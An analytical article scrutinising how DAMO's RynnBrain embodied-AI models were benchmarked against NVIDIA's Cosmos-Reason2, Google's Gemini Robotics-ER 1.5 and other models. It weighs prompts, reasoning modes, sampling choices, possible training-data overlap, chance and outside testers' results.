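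Clearing a table is the fairest of the four tests, and RynnBrain-Plan-30B did extremely well on it. But the task was more familiar to the model than it sounds, because the desk demonstrations already included putting pens in a holder and throwing away rubbish. The instruction, "Bus the table", doesn't specify whether to clear the pens away with the plates or put them in the holder. The demonstrations had shown RynnBrain-Plan which one DAMO wanted, while Gemini 3 Pro had to guess.

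A fairer test would train Qwen3-VL-30B on the same 300 demonstrations in the same conversation format. DAMO ran this kind of comparison for navigation, which makes the navigation gain believable. Without such a comparison, the planning results can't separate the benefit of RynnBrain's general training from the benefit of training on the demonstrations. They do support the narrower claim that a few hundred demonstrations are enough to make RynnBrain a useful planner for similar tasks, which could matter more to someone building a robot.

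Having a person carry out the model's instructions can hide the model's errors. An operator who reads "put the red pen first" may put the pen in the right place without noticing that the model's coordinates are off. Dang and colleagues don't mention hiding the model's name from the operator or the annotators, either of whom could have unintentionally favoured one model.

DAMO also connected RynnBrain-Plan to RynnBrain-VLA, so that a real robot arm carried out the plan without a person. It compared this pair with Gemini writing plans in words for π0.5, a robot control model from Physical Intelligence. Dang and colleagues report that Gemini and π0.5 often picked up or placed the wrong object when several looked the same. Adding coordinates to a plan could plausibly prevent such errors, but they give no success rates for either pair. Both the planner and the controller differed, and in DAMO's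 separate grasping trials π0.5 was worse at reaching for the right object, even when its instructions included coordinates.

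## How the comparison with Cosmos-Reason2 was run

DAMO almost certainly produced 27 of Cosmos-Reason2-8B's 28 scores by running the model itself. An asterisk marks reproduced scores, and it appears on all 14 results on other groups' embodied benchmarks and on seven of the eight results on general benchmarks. The six RynnBrain-Bench scores have no asterisk, presumably because DAMO built that benchmark and nobody else had run it yet. The remaining score, 71.9 on VideoMME, also has no asterisk. VideoMME is one of only three tests on which Cosmos-Reason2-8B beats RynnBrain-8B.

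Running a rival's model for comparison is normal practice. NVIDIA's published results overlap with DAMO's table on a single benchmark, so without its own runs DAMO could have listed only one score for Cosmos-Reason2. But a company that has spent months on a model knows which prompts suit it and notices when a score looks too low, and it has less reason to look for such problems in a competitor's results.

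### The one benchmark that NVIDIA also reported

The shared benchmark is ERQA, a set of 400 multiple-choice questions that Google wrote about robot scenes. The table lists DAMO's scores beside those NVIDIA published in April 2026.

| Model | DAMO's tables | NVIDIA's table |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-8B | 46.8 | none |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 46.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.8 | 44.0 |
| RynnBrain-2B | 42.3 | none |
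| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 37.8 | 37.75 |

DAMO's score for Cosmos-Reason2-8B is 2 points higher than NVIDIA's own. A careless or hostile run would more likely have lowered the score. NVIDIA added training data in March, so the two companies may have tested different versions. With NVIDIA's figure, RynnBrain-8B's lead would grow from 0.8 points to 2.8.

The 2B row comes from DAMO's July report. Li and colleagues list 37.8 there without an asterisk, so they apparently took the score from NVIDIA. Each company ran its own model in this comparison, and RynnBrain-2B leads by 18 questions. For the 8B model, Li and colleagues kept DAMO's score of 46.0, although NVIDIA had published a lower one three months earlier.

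The match on ERQA is only partly reassuring. ERQA uses still images and single-letter answers, so a match there doesn't show whether DAMO handled video or read coordinates correctly. Most of RynnBrain's largest leads are on tests that involve one or the other.

### Reasoning mode, prompts and frame rate

NVIDIA presents Cosmos-Reason2 as a reasoning model, but it doesn't reliably reason unless the user asks it to. *Prompt Guide Cosmos Reason 2*, by Lin, Li and Garzon, tells users to follow the question with an instruction to write out the reasoning between two markers and then answer. The table compares NVIDIA's advice with the settings DAMO published.

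| Setting | NVIDIA's advice | DAMO's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Add the instruction if reasoning is wanted | No such instruction in any published prompt |
| Length of answer | Allow at least 4,096 tokens for long reasoning | Not given |
| Video | 4 frames a second, as in training | 2 frames a second, up to 512 frames |
| Random sampling | On, at temperature 0.7, or 0.6 with reasoning | Off on most tests, temperature 0.2 on some |

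On five of the 14 outside benchmarks, DAMO's prompt for multiple-choice questions includes an instruction to give the option's letter "directly", so DAMO may have tested a reasoning model without its reasoning. This is uncertain because Dang and colleagues don't say whether they adapted the prompts for rival models, and in one of the examples from Lin and colleagues, the model reasons before captioning a video without being told to.

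Testing Cosmos-Reason2 without reasoning is defensible. NVIDIA's default sampling values are for answers without reasoning, so the company supports that use, and RynnBrain-8B had to answer under the same instruction. A robot that needs an answer within a second may also not have time for several paragraphs of reasoning. But the result doesn't show which model is better when both can reason before answering. DAMO ran a separate comparison with reasoning switched on, but left Cosmos-Reason2 out of it.

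Reasoning could have raised or lowered Cosmos-Reason2's scores. Step-by-step reasoning helped every model Google tried on ERQA, where a 1-point gain would put Cosmos-Reason2 ahead of RynnBrain-8B. It didn't help on average on VSI-Bench, and the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than the ordinary one in DAMO's location tests. The missing instruction is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap on VSI-Bench, but DAMO's table isn't enough to rule that out.

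The frame rate matters for only four of the 14 tests (VSI-Bench, EgoTaskQA, QAEgo4D and EgoTextVQA), because the other ten use still images. An average EgoTaskQA video lasts 37 seconds, which gives 74 frames at DAMO's rate and 148 at NVIDIA's. Doubling the rate might not have helped Cosmos-Reason2, though, because DAMO also limited the total pixels in a video. Under that limit, each frame can have about 340,000 pixels if there are 74 frames but only half that if there are 148, so the video would have shown movements in finer steps but objects in less detail.

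NVIDIA's prompt guide is also relevant to the 26-point gap on RefSpatial-Bench, the largest on any outside benchmark. Cosmos-Reason2 uses the same 0-to-1000 scale as RynnBrain, with the horizontal coordinate first, and NVIDIA's examples return points as JSON. DAMO's prompt for this test also specifies JSON, so an unfamiliar format is a less likely explanation for the low score there. RoboSpatial's prompt is more ambiguous because it specifies "normalized" locations without giving a range, so a model could reasonably answer with numbers between 0 and 1.

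### Settings chosen after seeing the scores

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. With sampling off, it always outputs the most probable one. With sampling on, it draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often a less probable token gets through. If the original probabilities are p, a temperature of T changes them to

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

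If a model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, it answers A every time with sampling off. It answers A about 88% of the time at DAMO's temperature of 0.2, and about 64% of the time at NVIDIA's recommended 0.7.

Dang and colleagues turned sampling off by default, which makes results easier to repeat. They turned it on for "certain pointing-related benchmarks" because they had seen that it could raise scores. They give ERQA, RoboSpatial and ShareRobot as examples, although ERQA's answers are letters rather than points, and they may have used sampling on other benchmarks too. For RefSpatial-Bench and ShareRobot, they also raised the minimum image size to about a million pixels.

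DAMO deserves credit for disclosing this, but it chose settings by looking at scores on the tests themselves. One danger is that the better score was partly luck. If a change of setting decided 40 of ERQA's 400 questions like a coin toss, scores under equally good settings would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Reporting the better of two runs would then add about 0.4 points on average, and the best of five about 0.9, while RynnBrain-8B leads Cosmos-Reason2-8B on ERQA by 0.8.

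The same choice can also favour one model for reasons other than chance. If DAMO saw RynnBrain improve at a temperature of 0.2 and then ran every model that way, Cosmos-Reason2 was tested at a setting chosen to suit RynnBrain. If DAMO searched for the best setting for each model separately, most of this advantage disappears. The technical report doesn't specify which models improved or whether every model was sampled in the same way.

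As a precaution, researchers usually choose settings on separate questions before running the test. The effect here is probably small. It could easily explain RynnBrain-8B's narrow leads on ERQA and ShareRobot-Trajectory, but it is unlikely to explain its 14-point lead on RoboSpatial or its 8-point lead on ShareRobot-Affordance.

### Training data that resembles the tests

Seven of the 14 outside benchmarks are closely related to datasets in DAMO's training data. That data includes VSI-590K, made by some of the people who made VSI-Bench; Robo2VLM, the source of Open-X VQA; and RefSpatial, the companion of RefSpatial-Bench. It also includes EgoTaskQA, QAEgo4D and ShareRobot, which share their names with the benchmarks. ShareRobot accounts for two of the seven benchmarks.

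Using such data is legitimate, because many benchmarks come with separate sets of questions for training and testing, and developers are supposed to train on the first. A leak happens when the test questions and their answers end up in the training data, so the model can remember an answer without working it out.

Test images or videos that also appear in the training data would be evidence of a leak. A much higher score on the original questions than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty would also be suspicious. Dang and colleagues report no check for overlap and don't specify which portions of the public datasets they used, so a leak is possible, but there is no sign of one. The QAEgo4D result is slight evidence against a leak, because a model that had memorised that test's answers should have scored higher than its base model, and RynnBrain-8B didn't.

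If benchmark data leaked into Qwen3-VL's training data, the leak would matter less for this comparison, because RynnBrain and Cosmos-Reason2 both started from that model and would have inherited the same advantage.

RynnBrain's training data may overlap with the ShareRobot benchmark less than the shared name suggests. DAMO lists ShareRobot with its data for questions about tasks, not with its affordance or trajectory data. RynnBrain may therefore never have trained on ShareRobot's marked points and paths, which would be consistent with its tiny gain on the trajectory test.

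NVIDIA's named training data looks quite different. NVIDIA lists six sets added for Cosmos-Reason2:

- EgoExo4D, with people filmed from their own viewpoint and from outside
- PerceptionTest, with questions about short videos
- Language Table, with a robot arm pushing blocks
- IntPhys, InfLevel and CLEVRER, which test intuitions about how objects behave

None of these is a companion to any of the 14 benchmarks. NVIDIA also reused the data for Cosmos-Reason1, the previous model, but did not list it on the same page, so that data could overlap with the benchmarks.

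Cosmos-Reason2 benefits from having trained on data related to the benchmarks NVIDIA chose. In March 2026, NVIDIA added VideoPhy2, a dataset about whether videos obey physics, to the training data. In NVIDIA's April results, Cosmos-Reason2-8B scores 36.8 on the VideoPhy2 benchmark, and its base model scores 28.2.

RynnBrain's lead on VSI-Bench therefore shows that it has learned to answer that kind of question about furnished indoor spaces. The lead is weaker evidence of how well it would do in a greenhouse or a ship's engine room, or on questions phrased differently. The benchmarks without a matching training set are a better guide to unfamiliar scenes, and RynnBrain-8B's leads on them are generally smaller: 14 points on RoboSpatial, 13 on MindCube, 8 on MMSI-Bench and less than 1 on ERQA. Even these benchmarks aren't completely unfamiliar to the model, because DAMO trained it on millions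 of other questions about space and location.

### How much could be chance

Every ERQA score in DAMO's and NVIDIA's tables matches a whole number of correct answers out of 400, the number of questions Google reports. The scores work out to 187 correct answers for RynnBrain-8B, 184 for Cosmos-Reason2-8B and 179 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

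For RynnBrain-8B on ERQA, this is 2.5 points, so the margin of error is about 5 points either way. Comparing the two models by their margins is a little too cautious, though, because both answered the same questions. A difficult set of questions would have lowered both scores. Only the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong can separate them. If RynnBrain alone was right on b questions and Cosmos-Reason2 alone on c, a standard test uses

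$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A z value above about 1.96 is hard to explain by chance. On ERQA, b − c is 3. DAMO doesn't give b and c separately, but if RynnBrain alone was right on 32 questions and Cosmos-Reason2 alone on 29, z would be only 0.4.

RynnBrain's lead could be due to chance under any other split too. Even if the models had differed on just three questions and RynnBrain had got all of them right, that would be weak evidence, since three coin tosses land the same way one time in four, so ERQA gives no reason to prefer either 8B model.

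RynnBrain-8B's 17.3-point lead on VSI-Bench is larger than the margin of error. The test has 5,130 questions, and if they were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be less than 2 points. They aren't fully independent, because they cover only 288 videos, and a model that gets one room wrong may miss several questions about it. But even if each video counted as a single question, the margin would be about 8 points, less than half of RynnBrain's lead.

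The results are similar for the smaller models. In the July tables from Li and colleagues, RynnBrain-2B beats Cosmos-Reason2-2B on all seven outside benchmarks, by between 4.5 and 29 points. Luck with the questions can't explain results this consistent, but an error in how DAMO ran NVIDIA's models could, since it would affect every run in the same way and a larger test wouldn't reduce it.

### Measuring both from the same starting point

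Since both 8B models started as Qwen3-VL-8B, RynnBrain's lead on any test is the sum of what DAMO's training added and what NVIDIA's training took away. If R, C and Q are the scores of RynnBrain, Cosmos-Reason2 and Qwen3-VL, then

$$R-C=(R-Q)-(C-Q)$$

The table gives these changes in points. It leaves out ShareRobot-Trajectory, which measures error and on which all three models score within 0.02 of each other. An asterisk marks the tests on which DAMO reports that it also ran the base model.

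| Benchmark | Matching data in DAMO's training | DAMO's change from base | NVIDIA's change from base | RynnBrain-8B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | yes | +10.7 | −6.6 | 17.3 |
| EgoTaskQA | yes | +14.7 | −2.1 | 16.8 |
| QAEgo4D | yes | −0.1 | +2.9 | −3.0 |
| Open-X VQA | yes | +14.2 | −4.8 | 19.0 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | yes | +5.8 | −20.3 | 26.1 |
| ShareRobot-Affordance | yes | +7.7 | +0.1 | 7.6 |
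| MMSI-Bench | no | +10.0 | +1.7 | 8.3 |
| ERQA | no | +2.0 | +1.2 | 0.8 |
| RoboSpatial | no | +14.9 | +0.8 | 14.1 |
| EgoTextVQA* | no | −7.3 | −12.4 | 5.1 |
| MindCube | no | +20.6 | +7.9 | 12.7 |
| Cornell-Grasp* | no | +5.4 | −3.1 | 8.5 |
| VMRD-Grasp* | no | +7.0 | +6.6 | 0.4 |

RynnBrain-8B leads Cosmos-Reason2 by 10.3 points on average. DAMO's training accounts for 8.1 of those points, and the other 2.2 come from Cosmos-Reason2 scoring below the model it started from. An average over such different tests is crude, but the split is useful because if DAMO ran Cosmos-Reason2 badly, that could have inflated only the 2.2 points.

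RynnBrain's average lead over Cosmos-Reason2 is 14.0 points on the tests with matching training data and 7.1 on the others. Most of the difference comes from Cosmos-Reason2, which lost 5 points on average against the base model in the first group and stayed about level in the second. RynnBrain's gain over the base model is nearly the same in both groups, at 8.8 and 7.5 points, so its larger lead in the first group does not show a large benefit from familiar questions.

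Cosmos-Reason2's score on RefSpatial-Bench is 20 points below its base model's, a gap that has a large effect on that average and is hard to trust. DAMO ran Cosmos-Reason2 on that test but apparently took the base model's 53.4 from elsewhere, so the two scores may come from different prompts or scoring programs. On the three tests where DAMO reports running both models, Cosmos-Reason2 scored 12 points lower than the base model on one, 3 lower on another and 7 higher on the third.

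On six tests, including EgoTaskQA and QAEgo4D, the score for the 30B version of the base model, Qwen3-VL, has an asterisk and the 8B score doesn't. Somebody else may have published only the 8B scores, but it seems more likely that DAMO forgot some asterisks.

NVIDIA's own figures also show a loss, but a smaller one. On Where2Place, a test of pointing to free space, NVIDIA lists 50 for Cosmos-Reason2-8B and 53 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The 32B version scored 5 points higher than its base on that test, so NVIDIA's training doesn't always harm pointing. A small loss at 8B is believable, but a 20-point loss would need confirmation from a second tester.

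In those figures, NVIDIA's training raised Cosmos-Reason2-8B's scores by 6 and 12 points over the base model on NVIDIA's own two tests of physical common sense and embodied reasoning. It brought no gain on the other two robotics tests in the table, ERQA and Where2Place. DAMO's three largest gains over the base model, between 25 and 29 points, were also on its own tests: RynnBrain-Object, RynnBrain-Area and RynnBrain-Spatial. DAMO's 20 embodied benchmarks include all six of its own but neither of NVIDIA's.

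## Scores for the three models from Google and other research groups

DAMO's February report has no scores for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but Google had published scores for the model four months earlier. Those scores cover five of the 14 embodied benchmarks that DAMO took from other groups. RynnBrain-8B scores well above ER 1.5 on VSI-Bench, RefSpatial-Bench and the pointing questions in RoboSpatial, and about the same on MindCube and RoboSpatial's yes/no questions. On ERQA, ER 1.5 leads by 8 points when it reasons before answering and by one question when it doesn't.

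### Google's own tests of ER 1.5

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* covers 15 public benchmarks. On four of them the model marks points in an image, and on the other 11 it answers questions about images or video. Google compared ER 1.5 with its predecessor, two general Gemini models and two versions of GPT-5, and combined each model's results into one score:

$$E=\frac{\bar S+\bar Q}{2}$$

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 averaged 52.6 on the four pointing tests and 66.5 on the 11 question tests, and the mean of those two averages is 59.6. GPT-5 averaged 30.8 and 71.4, for a mean of 51.1.

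Under this formula, each pointing test counts almost three times as much as each question test. If all 15 counted equally, ER 1.5's lead over GPT-5 would shrink from 8.5 points to 2.2. GPT-5 scored higher on 10 of the 11 question tests, and ER 1.5 scored higher on all four pointing tests. Google's description of ER 1.5 as state of the art therefore depends on its pointing scores. Giving pointing extra weight is defensible for a robot model, but pointing is also one of the skills on which RynnBrain scores far higher.

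On the Point-Bench questions about where to act on an object, ER 1.5 scored 70.9, while its predecessor, the first Gemini Robotics-ER, scored 87.9.

Google used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade answers on the question-answering tests, including the multiple-choice ones. Grading with a Google model could have biased the scores in favour of ER 1.5, but GPT-5's results on those tests suggest that any such bias was small.

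### ER 1.5 beside RynnBrain-8B

The two companies didn't always use the same questions or scoring rule, so some rows in this table are safer to compare than others.

| Benchmark | ER 1.5, thinking on | ER 1.5, thinking off | RynnBrain-8B | How well the tests match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | 54.8 | 47.0 | 46.8 | Same questions, same measure |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 48.5 | 41.8 | 59.2 | DAMO's scoring rule is unpublished |
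| RoboSpatial, pointing | 31.1 | 25.3 | 60.1 | Same kind of question, but possibly a different set |
| RoboSpatial, yes/no | 79.3 | 57.7 | 80.0 | Same kind of question, but possibly a different set |
| MindCube | 54.7 | 47.7 | 56.6 | Either company may have used the full or the small set |
| VSI-Bench | 45.8 | 39.9 | 71.0 | Google may have scored numerical answers differently |

ERQA is the cleanest comparison. With thinking on, ER 1.5 answered 219 of the 400 questions correctly and RynnBrain-8B answered 187, a gap probably too large to be luck. With thinking off, ER 1.5 answered 188 correctly.

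Byrne and Xia note that thinking is on by default in ER 1.5 but developers can turn it off. DAMO didn't prompt RynnBrain-8B to reason before answering. Whether ER 1.5 is better on questions like ERQA's therefore depends on how long the robot can wait, and the higher score is the relevant one for a robot planning the next ten minutes of work.

Thinking raised ER 1.5's score on 13 of Google's 15 benchmarks and its overall average from 56.7 to 62.8. The largest gain was on RoboSpatial's yes/no questions, where the model scored barely above chance without thinking. Its score fell by 7 points on BLINK, a test of basic visual perception, and by 2 on Point-Bench.

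Google also averaged three runs at each setting and found that a larger thinking budget improved performance less on pointing than on questions about images and video. More thinking is therefore unlikely to close the 29-point gap on RoboSpatial's pointing questions.

The VSI-Bench gap is wide enough that some error in the scoring would not close it. Google's models have scored roughly the same on this test regardless of who ran it. Google measured 51.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DAMO measured 48.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. *PhysBrain 1.5*, a September 2026 report on a competing robot model, gave 51.8 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. These results make it less likely that DAMO's settings caused Gemini 3 Pro's low score.

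Google's figures strengthen the suspicion that DAMO limited GPT-5.2's reasoning. Google measured 59.0 on ERQA for the older GPT-5 with its default thinking, almost 14 points above DAMO's score for GPT-5.2. RynnBrain's narrow lead over GPT-5.2 on ERQA is therefore very weak evidence that it performs better on that test.

Li and colleagues included an ER 1.5 column in DAMO's July report. Its scores exactly match Google's figures for the model with thinking turned on and have no asterisk, so DAMO evidently copied them rather than running its own test. DAMO could have filled in part of the missing column the same way in February.

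### Planning tests absent from DAMO's list

DAMO's 20 embodied benchmarks don't include any devoted to planning, such as the widely used EgoPlan-Bench2 and RoboVQA. In EgoPlan-Bench2, a model is given a first-person video of a task in progress and must choose the next step from four options. RoboVQA has questions about long robot tasks, such as what the robot should do next.

The developers of EmbodiedEvalKit, an open-source toolkit for scoring embodied models, tested ER 1.5. DeepCybo's *PhysBrain 1.5* team used the same toolkit to test RynnBrain 1.1-9B, the successor to RynnBrain-8B. According to its model page, the team used the toolkit's prompts and measures for all five tests in the table below. Both groups also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which gives a rough check on whether their scores are comparable.

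| Benchmark | ER 1.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B, toolkit developers | Qwen3-VL-8B, *PhysBrain 1.5* | RynnBrain 1.1-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPlan-Bench2 | 32.0 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 37.0 |
| RoboVQA | 32.6 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 60.9 |
| Cosmos-Reason (NVIDIA's test) | 53.7 | 64.0 | 60.6 | 64.3 |
| ERQA | 48.5 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| SAT (spatial relations) | 62.7 | 65.3 | 70.7 | 78.0 |

The two Qwen3-VL-8B runs scored almost the same on EgoPlan-Bench2 and ERQA. They differ by about 3 points on RoboVQA and Cosmos-Reason and by 5 on SAT. The SAT scores are all consistent with a 150-question test, so a 5-point difference could easily be chance.

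RynnBrain 1.1-9B scores 5 points higher than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on EgoPlan-Bench2, but neither model does well, since guessing would score 25. GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3 with its thinking set to low.

The 28-point gap on RoboVQA is weak evidence about planning. GPT-6 Astra scored 37.0 and Claude Opus 5 scored 36.0, both far below Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that is unlikely to plan robot tasks so much better than they do. The score probably depends heavily on how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answers, and RynnBrain 1.1's training data included RoboVQA.

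Four of the ER 1.5 scores probably come from Google's table, although the toolkit's developers say that they ran every model through the toolkit. Their scores on VSI-Bench, CV-Bench, EmbSpatial and OpenEQA are identical to Google's thinking-off scores, which is unlikely to be chance. Their SAT score differs from Google's thinking-off result by one question, which suggests that they also ran the remaining tests with thinking off. With thinking on, ER 1.5 might plan better than these scores suggest.

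Google's robot trials provide better evidence for ER 1.5's planning. Google gave two kinds of two-armed robot eight long tasks, such as sorting rubbish by local rules or restoring a desk to an earlier arrangement. One model made the plan and issued instructions, and the Gemini Robotics 1.5 VLA moved the arms.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
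| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Arm failed to carry out the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

The VLA was the same in both cases, so most of the improvement should come from the planner. DAMO's planning trials used different tasks and a person's hands, so these percentages can't be compared with RynnBrain-Plan's scores.

### RynnBrain and Cosmos-Reason2 in DAMO's July tests

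DAMO's July report is the only 2026 evaluation in this section that includes both RynnBrain and Cosmos-Reason2. *PhysBrain 1.5* evaluates Cosmos 3 Nano, NVIDIA's newer model, as does *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026), a report on another 8B robot model.

The July report added a comparison of the 2B models. It also added EmbSpatial, a benchmark missing in February that has questions about where objects are relative to each other. An asterisk marks the scores that DAMO says it measured itself.

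| Benchmark | RynnBrain-2B | Cosmos-Reason2-2B | RynnBrain-8B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 70.5 | 46.3* | 70.9 | 53.7* |
| MMSI-Bench | 34.1 | 27.8* | 39.6 | 31.3* |
| ERQA | 42.3 | 37.8 | 46.8 | 46.0* |
| RoboSpatial, yes/no | 64.9 | 65.3* | 80.0 | 76.3 |
| RoboSpatial, pointing | 65.6 | 11.5* | 60.1 | 24.6 |
| MindCube | 50.1 | 33.7* | 56.6 | 43.8* |
| EmbSpatial | 79.6 | 65.6* | 80.4 | 77.0* |
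| RefSpatial-Bench | 52.7 | 23.6* | 59.2 | 33.1* |

The 2B models are level on RoboSpatial's yes/no questions, but Cosmos-Reason2-2B scores 54 points lower on the pointing questions. It also does badly on RefSpatial-Bench, the other pointing test. DAMO's program may have misread many of this model's answers, as with the 8B model.

There is some reason to suspect the program. In the same report, DAMO measured only 33.0 for Cosmos 3 Nano on RoboSpatial's pointing questions. *PhysBrain 1.5* reports 74.4 for that model on Where2Place, which also tests pointing to free space, slightly above RynnBrain 1.1-9B's 72.7. The tests differ in difficulty, so this isn't proof, but one would expect a model that does this well on Where2Place to score higher than 33.0 on RoboSpatial's pointing questions.

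The gap between RynnBrain and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 is smaller at 8B than at 2B on the question tests ERQA, EmbSpatial and VSI-Bench. On VSI-Bench, it falls from 24 points to 17. Cosmos-Reason2 keeps improving with size on that test, and its 32B version reached 67.0, only 8 points behind the much larger RynnBrain 1.1-122B. On MindCube, however, the 32B version scored 39.4, below the 8B version.

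### What happens on tests that DAMO didn't choose

Cosmos 3 Nano isn't one of the two rivals in DAMO's claim, but comparisons with it are useful because they come from people with no stake in either company and include many tests that aren't in DAMO's reports. The table shows how many times each model scored higher.

| Report and tests | RynnBrain ahead | Level | Cosmos 3 Nano ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
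| *ACE-Brain-0.5*, 7 tests also in DAMO's February report | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| *ACE-Brain-0.5*, 11 other embodied tests | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| *ACE-Brain-0.5*, 6 driving tests | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| *PhysBrain 1.5*, 7 tests also in DAMO's July report | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| *PhysBrain 1.5*, 21 other tests | 9 | 0 | 12 |

The first report compares Cosmos 3 Nano with the February RynnBrain-8B, and the second compares it with the newer RynnBrain 1.1-9B. In both reports, RynnBrain scores higher than Cosmos 3 Nano on most of the benchmarks that DAMO also used and on fewer than half of the others. In DAMO's July tables, RynnBrain 1.1-9B beats Cosmos 3 Nano on all 13 benchmarks, counting RoboSpatial as one benchmark.

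A company trains its model on the skills it cares about and then picks tests of those skills, so this can happen without DAMO having done anything improper. But the number of records a model sets is weak evidence of how it will do on a test its makers didn't pick.

All seven RynnBrain-8B scores in the first row are identical to DAMO's, so the ACE-Brain team must have copied them. That row can't confirm DAMO's results.

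*PhysBrain 1.5* reports results from its own runs of every model, using each developer's recommended prompt where there was one and the same image resolution and number of video frames for all. RynnBrain 1.1-9B scored 65.9 on VSI-Bench, 9 points below DAMO's own figure. Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos 3 Nano each scored about 5 points below the figures in DAMO's tables, so a shared setting, such as fewer frames, probably explains much of the drop. RynnBrain still led Cosmos 3 Nano by more than 15 points, which is the best outside support for DAMO's claim that its models are good at measuring rooms from video.

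Over all 28 tests, however, RynnBrain 1.1-9B averaged 63.1 and Cosmos 3 Nano 62.3. RynnBrain's results on three pointing tests lowered its average. It scored 15.8 on VABench-Point, 29.9 on PixMo-Points and 45.5 on PointBench, all well below Qwen3-VL-8B's scores.

The scoring rule could be part of the reason. DeepCybo replaced the usual measure on its pointing tests with the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

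P is the share of the model's points that are correct, and R is the share of targets the model finds. If a table has five cups and the model correctly marks only one, P is 100% and R is 20%, so F1 is 33%. The usual measure, the share of points inside the correct region, would be 100%. F1 would heavily penalize a model that has learned to give one good point for the robot to act on, even though one point is enough for a robot that needs one cup.

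If RynnBrain had matched Qwen3-VL-8B on those three tests, its average would have been about 65.6, modestly higher than Cosmos 3 Nano's. That lead would be much smaller than the gaps in DAMO's tables.

### How promoting a model affects the tests

Each of these groups was also promoting its own model, which mostly distorts that model's scores. PhysBrain 1.5 came first among the open models with an average of 72.5, but its training data included companion sets for many of the 28 tests, among them MindCube, RoboVQA, RefSpatial-Bench and VLABench. It scored 76.4 on VLABench, compared with 44.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it started from.

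A group's choice of tests can also make all its rivals score poorly. On ScanRefer, which requires finding an object in a 3D scan from a description, ACE-Brain-0.5 scored 70.2, while RynnBrain-8B, Cosmos 3 Nano and two other models all scored 5.4. Four models of different quality wouldn't normally get the same score, so they probably gave no answers that the scoring program could use.

A table of abilities in *ACE-Brain-0.5* is even less reliable. It marks RynnBrain as unable to navigate, although the same report lists RynnBrain-Nav's navigation scores a few pages later. It also marks Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 as unable to monitor whether a task is succeeding, which Google presented as central to that model.

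None of this gives the groups an obvious reason to favour either RynnBrain or Cosmos 3 Nano. Their comparisons between other companies' models are more believable than those that include their own models, as long as they ran the other companies' models competently.

### How far two testers can disagree

The same model can get very different scores from different testers. *ACE-Brain-0.5* and DAMO's July report both list GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

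| Model | Benchmark | DAMO, July 2026 | *ACE-Brain-0.5* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | MindCube | 10.4 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | ERQA | 47.5 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | RefSpatial-Bench | 26.7 | 15.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MindCube | 21.0 | 43.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VSI-Bench | 44.4 | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | RoboSpatial | 38.0 | 37.3 |

The differences go in both directions, so DAMO wasn't consistently harsh in its scoring. But GPT-5.4 scored 10.4 on MindCube, where guessing scores 32. A model that capable shouldn't do worse than guessing, so DAMO's program most likely failed to read many of its answers. RynnBrain's July leads over closed models on MindCube are therefore nearly worthless as measurements.

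The same fault may explain one of the July report's main conclusions, that making a general model bigger can harm its spatial reasoning. Li and colleagues cite, among other evidence, Qwen3.5's MMSI-Bench scores, which fall from 28.3 at 2B to 13.4 at 9B and 9.2 at 122B. They attribute the effect to larger models relying more on patterns learned from language and less on the image.

That might happen, but the two larger models score below the 25 that guessing would give. The 30B Qwen3-VL also did in February, so unreadable answers are again a likely cause. Reading a sample of the answers would show which explanation is right.

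### RynnBrain 1.1 and its rivals in late 2026

RynnBrain 1.1 is clearly better than the February models on most of the tests that DAMO reports. The 9B version scores 86.9 on MindCube, up from 56.6 for RynnBrain-8B, and 47.0 on MMSI-Bench, up from 39.6. *PhysBrain 1.5*, a paper from outside DAMO, gives the 9B version similar scores of 82.1 and 46.0, so the gains appear to be real.

On ERQA, RynnBrain 1.1-9B scores 47.5, less than a point above RynnBrain-8B. The 122B version scores 54.3, two questions behind ER 1.5 with thinking on. Its base model, Qwen3.5-122B, scores 62.0, so DAMO's training made the largest model worse at this test. RynnBrain's score on RoboSpatial's yes/no questions also fell, from 80.0 for the February 8B model to 68.0 for the new 9B model, compared with 79.3 for ER 1.5.

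DAMO also trained the 2B and 9B versions to draw a three-dimensional box around an object, giving its distance, size and orientation. On SUN RGB-D, a set of indoor scenes recorded with depth cameras, the 9B version scored 41.1, while the first Gemini Robotics-ER, which is older than ER 1.5, scored 48.3. The scores are average precision, which is higher when a model finds more of the objects and adds fewer false ones. DAMO rarely reports a Google robot model ahead of its own.

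General models have become strong competitors for this kind of work. The scores in the table come from *PhysBrain 1.5*, which ran the closed models at their lowest thinking settings.

| Benchmark | RynnBrain 1.1-9B | Cosmos 3 Nano | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 65.9 | 50.4 | 59.8 | 51.8 | 21.3 |
| MindCube | 82.1 | 39.2 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
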